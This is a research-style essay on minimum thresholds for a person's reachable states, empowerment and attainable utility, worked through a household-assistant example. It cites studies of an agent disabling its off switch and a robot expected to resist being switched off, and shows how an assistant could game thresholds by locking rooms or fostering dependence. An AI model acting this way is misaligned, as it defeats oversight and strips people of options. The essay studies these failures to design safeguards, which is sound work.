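Krakovna and colleagues describe a softer treatment of similarity, in which a state earns partial credit according to how close the person can get to it. This helps in large models, where someone may never reach an exact state but can reach one much like it. It does not solve the cupboard problem. All ten cupboards are still reachable and earn full credit, so the level with the front door shut stays above 92%.

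Weights can directly reduce how much the cupboards count. Suppose the street has a weight of 5, the garden 2, each of the other 14 places 1 and each cupboard 0.1. The total is 22. Shutting the front door leaves 15, or 68%, which is clearly below the threshold. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that designers could learn such weights from human feedback.

However, giving the street more weight leaves other places with a smaller share. The assistant could lock both the cellar and the laundry room, leaving 20 of 22 units of weight, or 91%, although locking two places was not allowed when all 16 counted equally. Weights also can't protect more than nine essential states at once under a 90% threshold, because the threshold rules out the loss of a single state only if that state holds more than a tenth of the total weight.

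For essentials, the designer can list states that must stay reachable, such as being in the street, in the bathroom or at the medicine cupboard, and give each its own requirement. For example, the person might need to be able to reach the street within five minutes on 99% of attempts. Access to other states, however many, cannot offset a breach. Krakovna and colleagues accept that constraints work well when the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid, but consider them too inflexible as a general protection against side effects. An agent forbidden to make its starting state unreachable could never make an omelette, because breaking eggs is irreversible.

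A list also doesn't protect anything its author forgot. The household proposal would satisfy a list of street, bathroom and medicine cupboard, since it locks none of them. But it makes three other places unreachable, which lowers the count, so using both rules is more useful than using either alone.

### Why economists arrived at the count

Economists have studied a similar problem, namely how to rank sets of options by the freedom of choice they offer. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three plausible axioms leave only one ranking, which they themselves call the "naive principle" of counting the options. The axioms are:

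- Any two sets with a single option each offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing a shared option from both, does not change which of them offers more freedom.

The household example shows how the axioms lead to ranking sets of reachable states by size. The first axiom says that reaching only the kitchen offers as much freedom as reaching only the street. The third keeps the two equal when the garden is added to each, so kitchen and garden equal street and garden. The first axiom also makes the garden alone equal to the cellar alone, and adding the street to both makes street and garden equal to street and cellar. Kitchen and garden therefore equal street and cellar. Repeating these steps makes any two sets of the same size equal, and the second axiom ranks larger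 sets above smaller ones.

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, relaxed the axioms one at a time to see which matters most to the result. If an extra option is only required not to reduce freedom, one more ranking becomes possible, in which all sets are equal. If the third axiom covers adding options but not removing them, capped counts also become possible. With a cap of ten, the household's level would start at 10, and a 90% threshold would let the assistant lock seven places. Every ranking that remains possible still depends only on the number of options, so Foster concludes that the first axiom is the key one.

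The economist Amartya Sen objected to that axiom because it ignores the quality of the options. Someone who may only walk home and someone who may only hop home on one leg each have a single option, but most people would say the first has more effective freedom. In the household, the axiom ranks a person confined to the cellar and a person confined to the kitchen as equally free.

The third axiom does not account for variety. If one set contains only a cupboard and another only the street, adding a second cupboard to both leaves the sets equal under the axiom, although two cupboards offer less variety than a cupboard and a street. Economists who wanted to reward variety therefore introduced a measure of how similar two options are. Some rankings compare the range that a set spans, which favours the cupboard and the street. Range alone would let an assistant close every option between the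 extremes, and one proposal combines range with the number of options.

These replies require the designer to supply the similarities, which takes the same judgement as grouping. They also don't answer Sen's objection, since a varied set can consist entirely of bad options. Another approach considers all the preferences the person might turn out to have. Foster describes a ranking in which one set offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under every one of those preferences. He extends this to a complete ranking with a different kind of count, which reduces to the plain count when every conceivable preference is possible. Counting all states equally therefore amounts to assuming nothing about what the person might want.

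### Estimating choice from behaviour

An assistant often doesn't know what a person could do and can only observe what they actually do. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained assistants to increase the "choice" of another agent, which they call the leader. They estimated this choice from the leader's behaviour.

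Discrete choice is the number of different states the leader could be in after n steps, given how it behaves. Entropic choice is the entropy of the distribution over those states, so it also accounts for how likely each one is. It never exceeds the logarithm of discrete choice. For the person who makes half their trips to the kitchen, discrete choice is 16, which allows an entropic choice of up to 4 bits, but the actual value is only 2.95 bits.

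Neither measure separates the effect of the person's choices from chance. Suppose the person picks all 16 places equally often, but the lift ignores the button and stops at random at one of the eight places it serves. The person is still equally likely to end up at any of the 16 places, so discrete choice stays at 16 and entropic choice at 4 bits, although the person's choices now account for only 2.5 bits. Franzmeyer and colleagues correct for variety that the assistant creates by calculating entropy given the assistant's actions. This would lower entropic choice to 2.5 bits if the assistant were picking the stops, but would leave it at 4 bits if faulty wiring were causing the random stops.

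The experiments show how strongly the assistant's behaviour depends on the look-ahead n. In one grid, the leader could reach its target only if the assistant stood on a switch that held a door open. In another, the door was always open and the target lay in a dead end. The experiments tested look-aheads of 1, 3 and 12 steps and two discount factors. With longer look-aheads and the higher discount factor, the assistant held the door open in the first grid and kept out of the way in the second. With a short look-ahead and the higher discount factor, it blocked the hallway to the dead end, which kept the leader from its target. The discrete and entropic measures of choice led to the same behaviour.

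The assistant blocked the hallway because an agent in a dead end has few places to go in the next step or two. A threshold with a short horizon would create the same incentive. Suppose the person can reach six places within a minute from the hall but only two from the cellar. Walking down to the cellar cuts the number of reachable places by two thirds, so an assistant that must prevent such drops has a reason to stop them at the top of the stairs. With a 15-minute horizon, the person can reach all 16 places from either spot, so going to the cellar doesn't reduce the number.

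For larger tests, Franzmeyer and colleagues used a measure that needs less computation, the entropy of the leader's next action. In a game where two agents had to cooperate to collect apples, this entropy averaged 55% of its maximum when the leader had a cooperative partner and 19% when the partner acted at random. The leader's rewards were also far higher with the cooperative partner. These results support using the measure as a training signal, but a threshold on it would give false alarms when a person acts from settled habit, as a threshold on effective empowerment does.

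### Access without influence

Yang and colleagues object that a state can remain accessible only because other agents or outside forces bring it about. For example, a powered wheelchair might ignore its controls and take the person to all 16 places every day on its own timetable. With a one-day horizon, the count would be 16, even though nothing the person does affects where they go. Discounting doesn't remove the problem, because a discounted count still includes arrivals the person didn't cause.

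The objection applies fully to a count that includes every state the person has any chance of reaching. It is weaker against the sum of the probabilities of reaching each state, which fell from 16 to 12 when the lift became unreliable.

A designer can handle the wheelchair case by scoring each place on how much the person affects whether they end up there. The score is the probability that they get there when they try to, minus the probability that they end up there when they try to avoid it. A room behind a working door scores 1, and so does a floor served by a lift that always comes when called, even if the assistant operates the lift. Every place on the wheelchair's timetable scores 0, because the wheelchair takes the person there whatever they try to do.

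Separate work on freedom of choice has reached a similar point. *Measuring Freedom in Games* (Rommeswinkel, 2021) considers situations where outcomes depend on several people's decisions, and gives axioms under which a policy maker values freedom as the mutual information between people's strategies and the outcomes. This measure accounts for influence, but it is again in bits, the scale on which the household proposal passed.

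The designer can convert bits back into a number of places by raising 2 to the power of the person's empowerment. With the three rooms locked, this gives 13 places, so the proposal fails a 90% threshold, as it does under the plain count. The half-working lift also fails, and the wheelchair leaves only one place, so the person has no choice. The conversion accounts for reliability and influence, but recording ten cupboards as separate outcomes would still hide the loss of the front door.

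## Thresholds measured in attainable utility

If the household assistant keeps the roof terrace locked, someone who wants to hang out washing there can't do it, while someone who wants to cook is unaffected. Yet the lock reduces both people's empowerment and number of reachable states by the same amount. Attainable utility captures the difference because it has a separate level for each goal. A 90% threshold would therefore rule out the lock if applied to the washing goal, but not if applied to the cooking goal.

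### One goal and a set of goals

A designer describes a goal with a reward function R, which gives each state a number for how well it serves that goal. The attainable utility of the goal from state s is the largest total reward the person can expect to collect from there:

V(s) = max over policies of E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], starting from s₀ = s

The policies are the person's, the assistant's behaviour counts as part of the environment, and the discount factor γ is below 1. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) calls the list of values for a set of goals, one per goal, an attainable-utility profile.

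The idea comes from work on AI agents whose designers have specified the reward badly. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave an agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its task. The agent loses reward for each action in proportion to the total change in its attainable utility for those goals, compared with doing nothing. In tests on small grid worlds, as few as five random auxiliary goals were enough for the agent to avoid side effects such as wedging a crate in a corner, although the version that learned without a model of its world still disabled its off switch. Turner and colleagues take this as support for the view that abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together. If that holds for people, a threshold on a modest list of goals would also protect many unlisted ones. It would help less with something like a locked medicine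 cupboard, which affects very few goals.

As with relative reachability, a designer has to measure the person's abilities instead of the agent's. The original method penalises both increases and decreases in the agent's attainable utility. If it penalised only decreases, an agent facing shutdown could avoid it without penalty, since staying switched on raises its attainable utility. A minimum on the person's abilities only needs to count decreases.

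A large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. Turner and colleagues used a default penalty weight of 0.67 and a reward of 1 for finishing the task. Finishing ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero, which incurred a penalty of 0.67 and left the agent with a net gain of 0.33. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, the method offers no principled way to choose the weight for a given safety target and no guarantee on how often violations occur. The paper proposes adjusting the weight during operation to control the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but this does not set a minimum level of attainable utility for any one person.

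### Why a percentage needs a true zero

Suppose the goal is a pleasant afternoon, which is worth 10 with the garden open and 8 with it locked. Locking the garden loses 20% of the value, which violates a threshold that requires keeping 90%. Adding 90 to every value doesn't change the person's preferences, since they still prefer the open garden by the same margin. But the afternoon is now worth 100 with the garden open and 98 with it locked, so the loss is only 2% and the threshold allows it.

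Subtracting 20 from the original values gives −10 and −12. The threshold would then be 90% of −10, or −9. This is higher than the person's current level, so the rule would be broken before the assistant did anything.

As Turner and colleagues point out, multiplying a reward function by a positive number or adding a constant to it leaves the best policy the same, so we can't infer the right zero point from the person's choices. Even a small constant can have a large effect on the total because it is added at every step. With their default discount factor of 0.996, an extra reward of 0.36 per step adds 90 to the total.

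Adding a constant to every value doesn't affect whether an action breaks a limit on absolute loss, but changing the unit can. If the assistant may reduce the person's attainable utility by at most 1 point, the locked garden breaks the limit with a loss of 2 points. Dividing every value by 10 reduces that loss to 0.2, which the same limit allows.

Turner and colleagues divide their penalty by the agent's total attainable utility when it does nothing. The result no longer depends on the unit of utility, but it still depends on where zero is set. Adding 90 to every utility, for example, would change a loss of 2 from a fifth of 10 to a fiftieth of 100. Their formula therefore requires positive rewards, and in their experiments they drew the auxiliary rewards from between 0 and 1, which fixes the zero by convention.

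They also mention dividing by the penalty of some mild action. Both quantities are differences, so the constant cancels here too. In the household, the rule might be that no change may reduce the person's attainable utility by more than three times as much as a five-minute wait for the lift does. This rule needs no zero point, but it protects a goal less if waiting is especially harmful to that goal.

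### A stated worst outcome, or a probability

A designer can fix the zero by naming the worst and best outcomes and placing every value between them:

scaled utility = (value − worst) / (best − worst)

Adding 90 to every value no longer changes the result, because the worst and best outcomes shift by the same amount. But the choice of the worst outcome matters a great deal. The table uses the original values of 10 and 8.

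| Stated worst outcome | Its value | Loss from locking the garden | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| An afternoon indoors | 8 | 100% | fails |
| An afternoon ill in bed | 0 | 20% | fails |
| A serious accident | −90 | 2% | passes |

A worse outcome at the bottom of the scale lets the assistant take away more. The best outcome doesn't affect the percentage, because changing it rescales both values equally, and it matters only when the designer combines several goals.

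The alternative is to treat a goal as something that either happens or doesn't, and use the probability that the person attains it, as Heitzig and Potham did in their 2025 paper. Zero means no chance and 1 means certainty, regardless of anyone's preferred units. Using probabilities also prevents one goal from dominating a total just because its rewards are large numbers.

Counting each goal only as achieved or not ignores degrees of success. The designer can restore some of them by listing several goals, such as spending at least one hour in the garden and spending at least two. A threshold set as a percentage of the current probability of success can also allow many more failures when that probability is high. If the person now gets their medicine on 99% of attempts, a 90% threshold lets this fall to 89.1%, which makes failures almost eleven times as common.

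### Heitzig and Potham's measure, step by step

The 2026 paper by Heitzig and Potham builds a measure of one person's power from such probabilities:

1. List the person's possible goals. Each goal is a set of states in which it counts as attained, and every state must belong to at least one goal.
2. For each goal g, calculate the capability C(g). It is 1 if the person has already attained the goal. Otherwise it is γ times the expected capability at the next step, and 0 if everything ends first. This makes C(g) the probability of attaining the goal, discounted for delay.
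3. Raise each capability to the power ζ (zeta), a number above 1.
4. Add up the results over all goals.
5. Take the logarithm to base 2, which gives the person's power in bits.

In one line, power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ.

Step 2 resembles the reachability that Krakovna and colleagues use, but it models how the person would actually pursue each goal, including mistakes, instead of assuming the best possible policy. Heitzig and Potham derive much of the formula from axioms, but their axioms for C(g) allow other formulas, and they describe simple discounting as a pragmatic choice.

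The exponent ζ expresses a preference for reliability. Suppose that, not counting any goal already met, a person has four goals, each attainable with probability one half. With ζ = 1, the sum is 4 × 0.5 = 2, so their power is 1 bit, the same as a free choice between two certain outcomes. With ζ = 2, the sum is 4 × 0.25 = 1, so their power is 0 bits. For the half-working home lift, the sum is 12 with ζ = 1 and 10 with ζ = 2.

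Heitzig and Potham argue for ζ = 2 because it makes the scale of power symmetric around zero. If the person fully controls which of k outcomes happens, their power is log₂ k. If the k outcomes are equally likely whatever the person does, ζ = 2 makes their power −log₂ k, equally far below zero. This argument includes no evidence about how much people value reliability.

An axiom behind the exponent requires power to rise when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. A person can therefore stay above a minimum threshold on power while losing some access to the less attainable goal. Suppose the person can reach the garden with probability 0.5 and the kitchen with probability 0.6, and the assistant changes these to 0.4 and 0.7. With ζ = 2, the sum of the squared probabilities rises from 0.61 to 0.65, although the chance of reaching the garden falls by a fifth.

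The logarithm also brings back the problem of the zero. A person at zero bits still has power, equivalent to being certain of achieving one goal. For the person with four goals, each with a 50% chance of success, 90% of 0 bits is still 0, so a percentage threshold would allow no loss. A person who is sent at random to one of 16 places has a level of −4 bits, which is already below the 90% threshold of −3.6. Counting a goal that the person has already met adds 1 to the sum and keeps the level from going negative, but a person at zero bits would still have some power.

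A designer who wants a percentage can apply it to the sum before the logarithm, where zero means that no goal is attainable. The designer can also require no loss at all, because comparing two levels doesn't require a meaningful zero. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham give such a constraint for the combined power of everyone affected. It permits an action only if the expected long-term outcome is at least as good as keeping power constant at its present level.

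The result also depends on the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list can distort the measure, by mistake or through manipulation, because some goals come in many more variations than others. Ten goals about kitchen cupboards would make the loss of the front door count for less, just as ten recorded cupboards do in a count of states. They suggest making every state a goal, which avoids a separate list, but states that differ only in the cupboards would still have this effect.

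### When more options lower the level

Heitzig and Potham prove their result about long menus for a person who chooses once from k options, each fulfilling a different goal, and sometimes picks the wrong one. The person is Boltzmann-rational, which here means that they are e^β times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other one. A higher β means fewer mistakes. The chance of picking the right option is

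C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

and power is log₂(k × C^ζ). It peaks at about k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

Suppose the person chooses a destination on a panel with one button for each place, and is nine times as likely to press the button they want as any given one of the others. With ζ = 2, the best number of places is eight.

| Places offered | Chance of pressing the right button | Sum before the logarithm | Power in bits |
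|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 2.25 | 1.17 |
| 8 | 56% | 2.53 | 1.34 |
| 13 | 43% | 2.39 | 1.26 |
| 16 | 38% | 2.25 | 1.17 |

Locking the cellar, the laundry room and the roof terrace would raise this person's level by 6%. The assistant could lock 12 of the 16 places without changing the level. Conversely, if a person had eight places and gained eight more, their sum would drop to 89% of what it was, which breaks a 90% threshold even though nobody has taken anything from them.

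The peak depends on the exponent as well as on the mistakes. With ζ = 1, the sum always grows with the number of options, from 3 with four places to 6 with 16. A designer who chooses ζ = 2 therefore also decides that fewer, more reliable options can be worth more than many less reliable ones.

The estimate of β matters just as much. Each locked place lowers the level for someone who never presses the wrong button, but an assistant that underestimates a person's competence could lock many rooms and still appear to meet the threshold. The proof concerns a single choice from a flat menu. Heitzig and Potham give no data on whether real people's mistakes follow the formula.

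An assistant can also deal with a person's mistakes without removing options. In another of their examples, a person asks a robot to do one of two things and makes a mistake 10% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.99, each goal has a capability of 0.89 if the robot acts at once. If the robot asks for confirmation once, the capability rises to 0.96, and both options remain available. A designer could require the assistant to try such measures before it may count having fewer options as an improvement.

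### The average over goals and each goal separately

A threshold on the average lets gains on some goals offset losses on others. Suppose a person has ten goals, each attainable with probability 0.8. The assistant raises nine of them to 0.9 but makes the tenth, going out to the street, impossible. The average rises from 0.80 to 0.81. With ζ = 2, Heitzig and Potham's sum rises by 14%.

A threshold on each goal prevents this by requiring every goal to stay at or above 90% of its own reference level. The table applies the rules to a household where each goal is to be in a particular one of the 16 places within 15 minutes. It ignores delay within that time and assumes the person makes no mistakes. The figures are percentages of the original level, with ζ = 2 for the sum and the bits.

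| Change | Average over goals | Sum before the logarithm | Power in bits | Lowest single goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One place locked | 94%, passes | 94%, passes | 98%, passes | 0%, fails |
| Three places locked | 81%, fails | 81%, fails | 93%, passes | 0%, fails |
| Lift answers half of calls | 75%, fails | 63%, fails | 83%, fails | 50%, fails |
| Every journey succeeds 95% of the time | 95%, passes | 90.25%, passes | 96%, passes | 95%, passes |

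Only the per-goal rule stops the assistant from locking a single place. But the rule can be too strict to work, because almost anything that helps with one goal slightly reduces the attainable utility of another. Turner and colleagues found that low discount factors led to large penalties for ordinary movement, because their agent's attainable utilities then depended heavily on its immediate surroundings. A powered wheelchair under a per-goal rule would have the same problem. If γ is 0.95 per minute, taking the person three minutes farther from the cellar lowers the attainable utility of reaching it by 14%, so the chair would have to refuse the trip even if the person had asked for it. With γ at 0.99, the chair could go ten minutes farther from the cellar.

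People also give up options on purpose. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that has a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. An assistant that had to prevent every such loss would obstruct the family's own decision. A per-goal rule therefore has to exempt losses that follow from the person's choices, and it needs a list short enough that every goal on it deserves a veto. (A designer can go further and require each goal to hold up whatever the assistant does, which turns the threshold into a worst-case guarantee.)

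### From effective empowerment to average reward

If a threshold on effective empowerment also protected attainable utility, the designer would not need a list of goals at all. The theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* provides a link between the two, under these assumptions:

- The person's reward function comes from a uniform distribution, in which no state is favoured in advance.
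- Under some behaviour of the person and the assistant, every state has a positive probability of occurring.
- The person is Boltzmann-rational, with β again describing how reliably they choose what serves their goal.

For a sufficiently long horizon, meaning a γ close enough to 1, the theorem states that

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

Here E is the person's effective empowerment, summed over time with discounting and measured in nats, and e is about 2.718. J is the person's expected reward, averaged over starting states and over all the reward functions they might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rearranging gives J ≥ (e/β) × √E. If β is 5 and E is 0.25 nats, J is at least 0.27. Keeping E above a threshold therefore guarantees a minimum J.

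The second assumption fails if a flood has ruined the cellar for good, because no behaviour can make it usable again. The assumption can still hold while the assistant keeps the cellar locked, because the assistant could open it instead.

J is an average, so a minimum of 0.27 can be met even if the reward for a particular goal is near zero. The uniform distribution also gives very little weight to people who care mainly about one thing. With 16 places, only about one reward function in 2,000 puts more than half of its weight on a single place. Someone who mainly wants to get out to the street is in that small group, and the average would barely change if the assistant kept them inside.

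According to the paper, the argument can work for other distributions but generally needs a correction term favouring states that are more likely to matter. A designer could use such a term to give the street more weight. However, the designer would then need to know something about what the person wants, and the method was meant to avoid inferring that.

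## A fixed fraction of the person's current level

A designer can require the assistant to keep the person's control at or above a fixed fraction of its current level, such as 90%. This rule is attractive because the designer doesn't have to decide how much control anyone ought to have. The designer measures the person's current level and picks a percentage, which can be the same for someone who can reach 16 places and someone who can reach 160.

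For this rule, the designer has to define "current", because the person's level keeps changing. It could mean the level on the day of installation, the latest level, the level the person would have without the assistant, or the best level so far.

Suppose the person could reach all 16 places on the day of installation, with the assistant opening every door. A neighbour then let them use a courtyard for one summer, which made 17. The neighbour has since closed the courtyard and the assistant has locked the roof terrace, so the person can now reach 15. Without the assistant they could reach only 12, because four of the doors are too heavy for them.

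| Reference level | Places | Places that must remain (90% by count) | Places that must remain (90% by bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At installation | 16 | 15 | 13 |
| Latest | 15 | 14 | 12 |
| Without the assistant | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Best so far | 17 | 16 | 13 |

By count, the best level so far would have ruled out locking the terrace. The level at installation allows that lock but no others. The latest level allows one more, and the level without the assistant allows four more.

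Research on AI side effects, the incidental damage an agent does while carrying out a task, compares similar reference points, called baselines. Krakovna and colleagues describe three. The starting-state baseline is the situation when the agent began, which corresponds to the level at installation. The inaction baseline is what the situation would be if the agent had done nothing since then, which corresponds to the level without the assistant. The stepwise inaction baseline is what the situation would be if the agent had skipped only its last action. It resembles the latest level because it resets at every step, but it leaves out changes that the agent did not cause. The best level so far matches none of the three and is closer to the rule, suggested by Heitzig and Potham, that power must never decrease.

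### The level at installation

A fixed reference is easy to measure and prevents a gradual decline, but it also counts losses that the assistant didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent can reach its goal just as quickly without touching the dish. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state. When a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty used the starting state as its baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt.

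The household assistant could interfere in the same way. If the person rents the laundry room and the roof terrace to a lodger, the person can reach only 14 places, below the threshold of 15. The assistant could satisfy the rule by keeping the lodger out, even though it has locked nothing itself.

The rule may also be useless if nobody can restore the starting point, as with the flooded cellar. In the sushi test, Krakovna and colleagues tried penalizing the agent when it could not return to the exact starting state. No action could restore that state, so the penalty stayed at its maximum and did not influence the agent.

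The level at installation can also be unusually low. Someone who installs the assistant while recovering from a hip operation might be able to reach only three places. After they recover and can reach all 16 places, the assistant may lock 13 of them.

### The latest level

If the designer resets the reference level after every change, small losses can accumulate. The table shows the fewest places the assistant can leave available to the person after each change if it must keep at least 90% of the level just before that change.

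| Changes so far | Places left, by count | Places left, by bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 15 | 13 |
| 2 | 14 | 11 |
| 3 | 13 | 9 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 5 | 11 | 7 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 7 | 9 | 6 |

Every change satisfies the rule, yet the person ends up with nine places if the level is measured by count, or six if it is measured in bits. The decline stops there only because places come in whole numbers. With nine places, the threshold is 8.1, so the assistant cannot go down to eight. With six, the threshold in bits equals about 5.02 places, so the assistant cannot go down to five.

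On a continuous measure, the level can keep falling with each reset. With a 90% threshold, the level after n resets can be as low as 0.9^n of the original, which is 48% after seven resets and 4% after thirty. If the level is the probability that the person reaches the garden when they want to, the assistant could lower it from 100% to 4% in a month of daily resets. A stricter percentage only slows the decline, and even at 99%, a year of daily resets could leave less than 3%.

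The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, has the same weakness when a designer uses it for a threshold. The threshold compares each action only with the present situation, so the assistant may cause another 10% loss every time. The baseline works better for a penalty, because the agent is penalized for each loss when it causes it, and ten small losses bring about the same total penalty as one large one.

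*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline for a penalty on harmful changes, because the agent then isn't penalised repeatedly for a single action and isn't penalised for doing nothing. A threshold can keep both advantages if the assistant compares each action with doing nothing, adds any loss to a running total, and must keep that total within 10% of the level at installation. In the household this allows a total loss of 1.6 places, so the assistant can keep only one place locked at a time. Places lost to the lodger or to a flood don't count, and the total falls again when the assistant reopens a place.

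This running total can still miss delayed losses. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase is intact at first, and when it later reaches the end of the belt, it would break even if the agent did nothing. Similarly, an assistant could program the cellar door to lock itself next Monday. The person's level doesn't change when the assistant programs the lock, and on Monday the door locks without any further action.

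The remedy is to simulate the outcomes of acting and of not acting, then compare them. The simulation has to run far enough ahead to include the lock, so it can't end on Sunday.

Simulating ahead can also remove the incentive to undo harm. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it, so it gains nothing by closing it. An assistant that locks the garden while a contractor works there would likewise have no reason to unlock it afterwards, unless doing so reduces its running total.

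### The level without the assistant

If the minimum is a fraction of the level the person would have without the assistant, the assistant has no reason to interfere with the lodger, who would have taken the rooms anyway. In the sushi test, agents with an inaction baseline, which compares outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, left the dish alone.

But this reference can allow large losses. The person could reach 12 places without the assistant, so the threshold is 11 by count. If all 16 places are open, the assistant may close the four it made accessible and one more.

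Krakovna and colleagues found a related problem they call offsetting. They rewarded an agent for taking a vase off a conveyor belt. The vase would have fallen and broken without the agent, so the intact vase counted as a departure from the inaction baseline. With several of the penalties they tested, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A minimum threshold doesn't encourage this, because it doesn't limit how far the person can be above the reference. However, it doesn't stop the assistant from withdrawing its help either.

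The designer also has to define "without the assistant". If nobody had installed the assistant, the person could open 12 of the doors by hand. If it were installed but did nothing, its motorised doors might all stay shut, confining the person to the room they were in. The reference level would then be a single room, and the assistant could lock everything else and still meet the threshold.

Krakovna and colleagues mention both definitions and use the second, in which the agent is present but idle. They acknowledge that this can go wrong, for example when an agent is driving on a winding road. Doing nothing would lead to a crash, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Lindner and colleagues also warn that doing nothing can be disastrous when a task requires continuous control. They suggest that experts could design a safe default behaviour instead, although this takes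 time and is not always feasible.

A sensible default for the household is that every door opens when the person asks. This brings the reference back to 16, but it requires judging what the person should be able to do, which the percentage rule was meant to avoid.

Even with a clear definition, nobody can observe what would have happened without the assistant, and chance may allow several outcomes. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a set of simulated environments for testing side effects, handles this by comparing the range of outcomes with and without the agent. Suppose that, without the assistant, a person would have an even chance of staying well and reaching 12 places or falling ill and reaching six. The average is nine, so a 90% threshold would be 8.1. The assistant could then leave someone who stays well with nine places, a quarter fewer than they could have reached on their own.

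### The best level so far

Basing the threshold on the person's best level so far prevents the slide and protects every improvement, but it also gives the assistant a reason not to offer temporary help. If the assistant takes the person on a week's holiday with 24 extra places to visit, the best level rises to 40 and the threshold to 36. When the person comes home to their 16 places, they fall below the threshold, so an assistant that has to obey the rule would do better to avoid the trip.

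Measurement errors cause a similar problem, because the highest of many readings is usually too high. Suppose the person's true level is constant but readings vary by up to 6% in either direction. The best reading will eventually be close to 106% of the true level, which puts the threshold at about 95% of the true level. A reading of 94% then falls below the threshold even though the person's true level hasn't changed. A designer can reduce these false alarms by using an average over several weeks instead of a single reading, which also gives less weight to short-lived gains.

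### Gains from the assistant and the right to remove it

If the reference level includes gains that depend on the assistant, switching the assistant off would take the person from 16 places to 12, below the threshold of 15. The assistant would then have a reason to resist being switched off, like the robot that Heitzig and Potham expect to disable its destroy button.

They find that the same robot will usually let people pause it unless a pause or the robot's destruction is too likely, or the person has much more power with its help than without it. A person who has gained a lot from the robot may therefore be less able to pause it.

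Using the person's level without the assistant as the reference avoids this problem, since switching the assistant off leaves the person exactly at that level. A designer who prefers the level at installation can measure it before turning the assistant on, which gives 12 instead of 16, but the rule then doesn't protect the assistant's later gains. Alternatively, the designer can include those gains in the reference level and explicitly exempt the assistant's removal from the rule.

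### Illness and disuse

Suppose someone falls ill and can reach only six places on their own, but can still reach all 16 with the assistant's help. If the reference is the level at installation, the assistant must keep 15 places accessible and so compensate for the illness. If the reference is the level without the assistant, the threshold drops from 11 places to six, so the person loses protection as they become more dependent on the assistant.

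Disuse can also reduce unaided ability, and the assistant may be the cause. Ding, Wang and colleagues argue in *Combodied Agents* (2026) that AI can improve someone's work while leaving the person less capable, for example by producing a better document that its author understands less. They cite studies in which people who used AI put in less mental effort or relied too heavily on its output. These studies support the concern but do not establish how quickly abilities decline or whether motorised doors would have the same effect.

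Suppose that after two years of motorised doors, the person can reach only eight places unaided instead of 12. If "without the assistant" means switching it off today, the threshold falls from 11 places to eight, so the assistant gets more freedom by making the person dependent. If it means never having installed it, the reference stays at 12, because the person would have kept opening doors by hand. An illness that would have happened anyway lowers the reference under both definitions. The second definition therefore assigns responsibility correctly, but the designer has to estimate how much of the decline disuse caused.

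A simpler safeguard is a second threshold on what the person can do with the assistant switched off, measured against their unaided level at installation. A fall from 12 places to eight would break this threshold even if all 16 remained accessible with help. Ding and colleagues similarly propose judging an AI system partly by the abilities people retain. Illness would also break the threshold, so a breach should lead to human review instead of an automatic response. Otherwise, the assistant might withdraw help that a sick person needs to try to restore their strength.

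### People who start with very little

A person who starts out confined to one room has one option and therefore 0 bits of empowerment. A threshold of 90% of that level is also 0, so the assistant meets it without opening the door. Counting the places the person can reach, instead of measuring in bits, gives a level of 1, but this offers no more protection because a person can always reach the place they are already in.

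A person with two places, by contrast, has 1 bit of empowerment, so the threshold is 0.9 bits and the assistant may not lock either place. The rule protects a person's last real choice, but it doesn't help someone who starts without one.

Heitzig and Potham's combined measure gives more weight to people with little power. When its parameter for inequality aversion is 2, no gain to three people who each start with 1 bit can make up for reducing a fourth person from 1 bit to 0. A robot that maximises the measure also has a strong reason to raise someone from 0 bits to 1. A threshold set as a fraction of the person's own level gives the assistant a reason to raise that level only if the reference level is higher than their present one. Someone who could reach 16 places when the assistant was installed and is now confined to one room is far below the threshold of 15, so the assistant has to help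 them regain access. Someone who has never had more than one room, and would have no more without the assistant, gets no such help under any of the four reference levels. To protect that person, the designer would need a minimum that does not depend on their own level, such as a population norm.

### Comparing the assistant with a random one

Yang and colleagues showed experimentally how much the choice of reference can matter. They simulated five-by-five grids containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that helps only the user. The user and the bystander each earn a point for reaching a goal, which then reappears elsewhere. Boxes can block their way, and every layout starts with boxes next to the user for the assistant to clear.

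Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. In each layout they trained one assistant to maximise the user's effective empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help them reach it. For each trained assistant, they compared the bystander's effective empowerment over three-step horizons with its value under an assistant that acted at random. The table shows the share of layouts in which the trained assistant left the bystander with less effective empowerment than the random one did.

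| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
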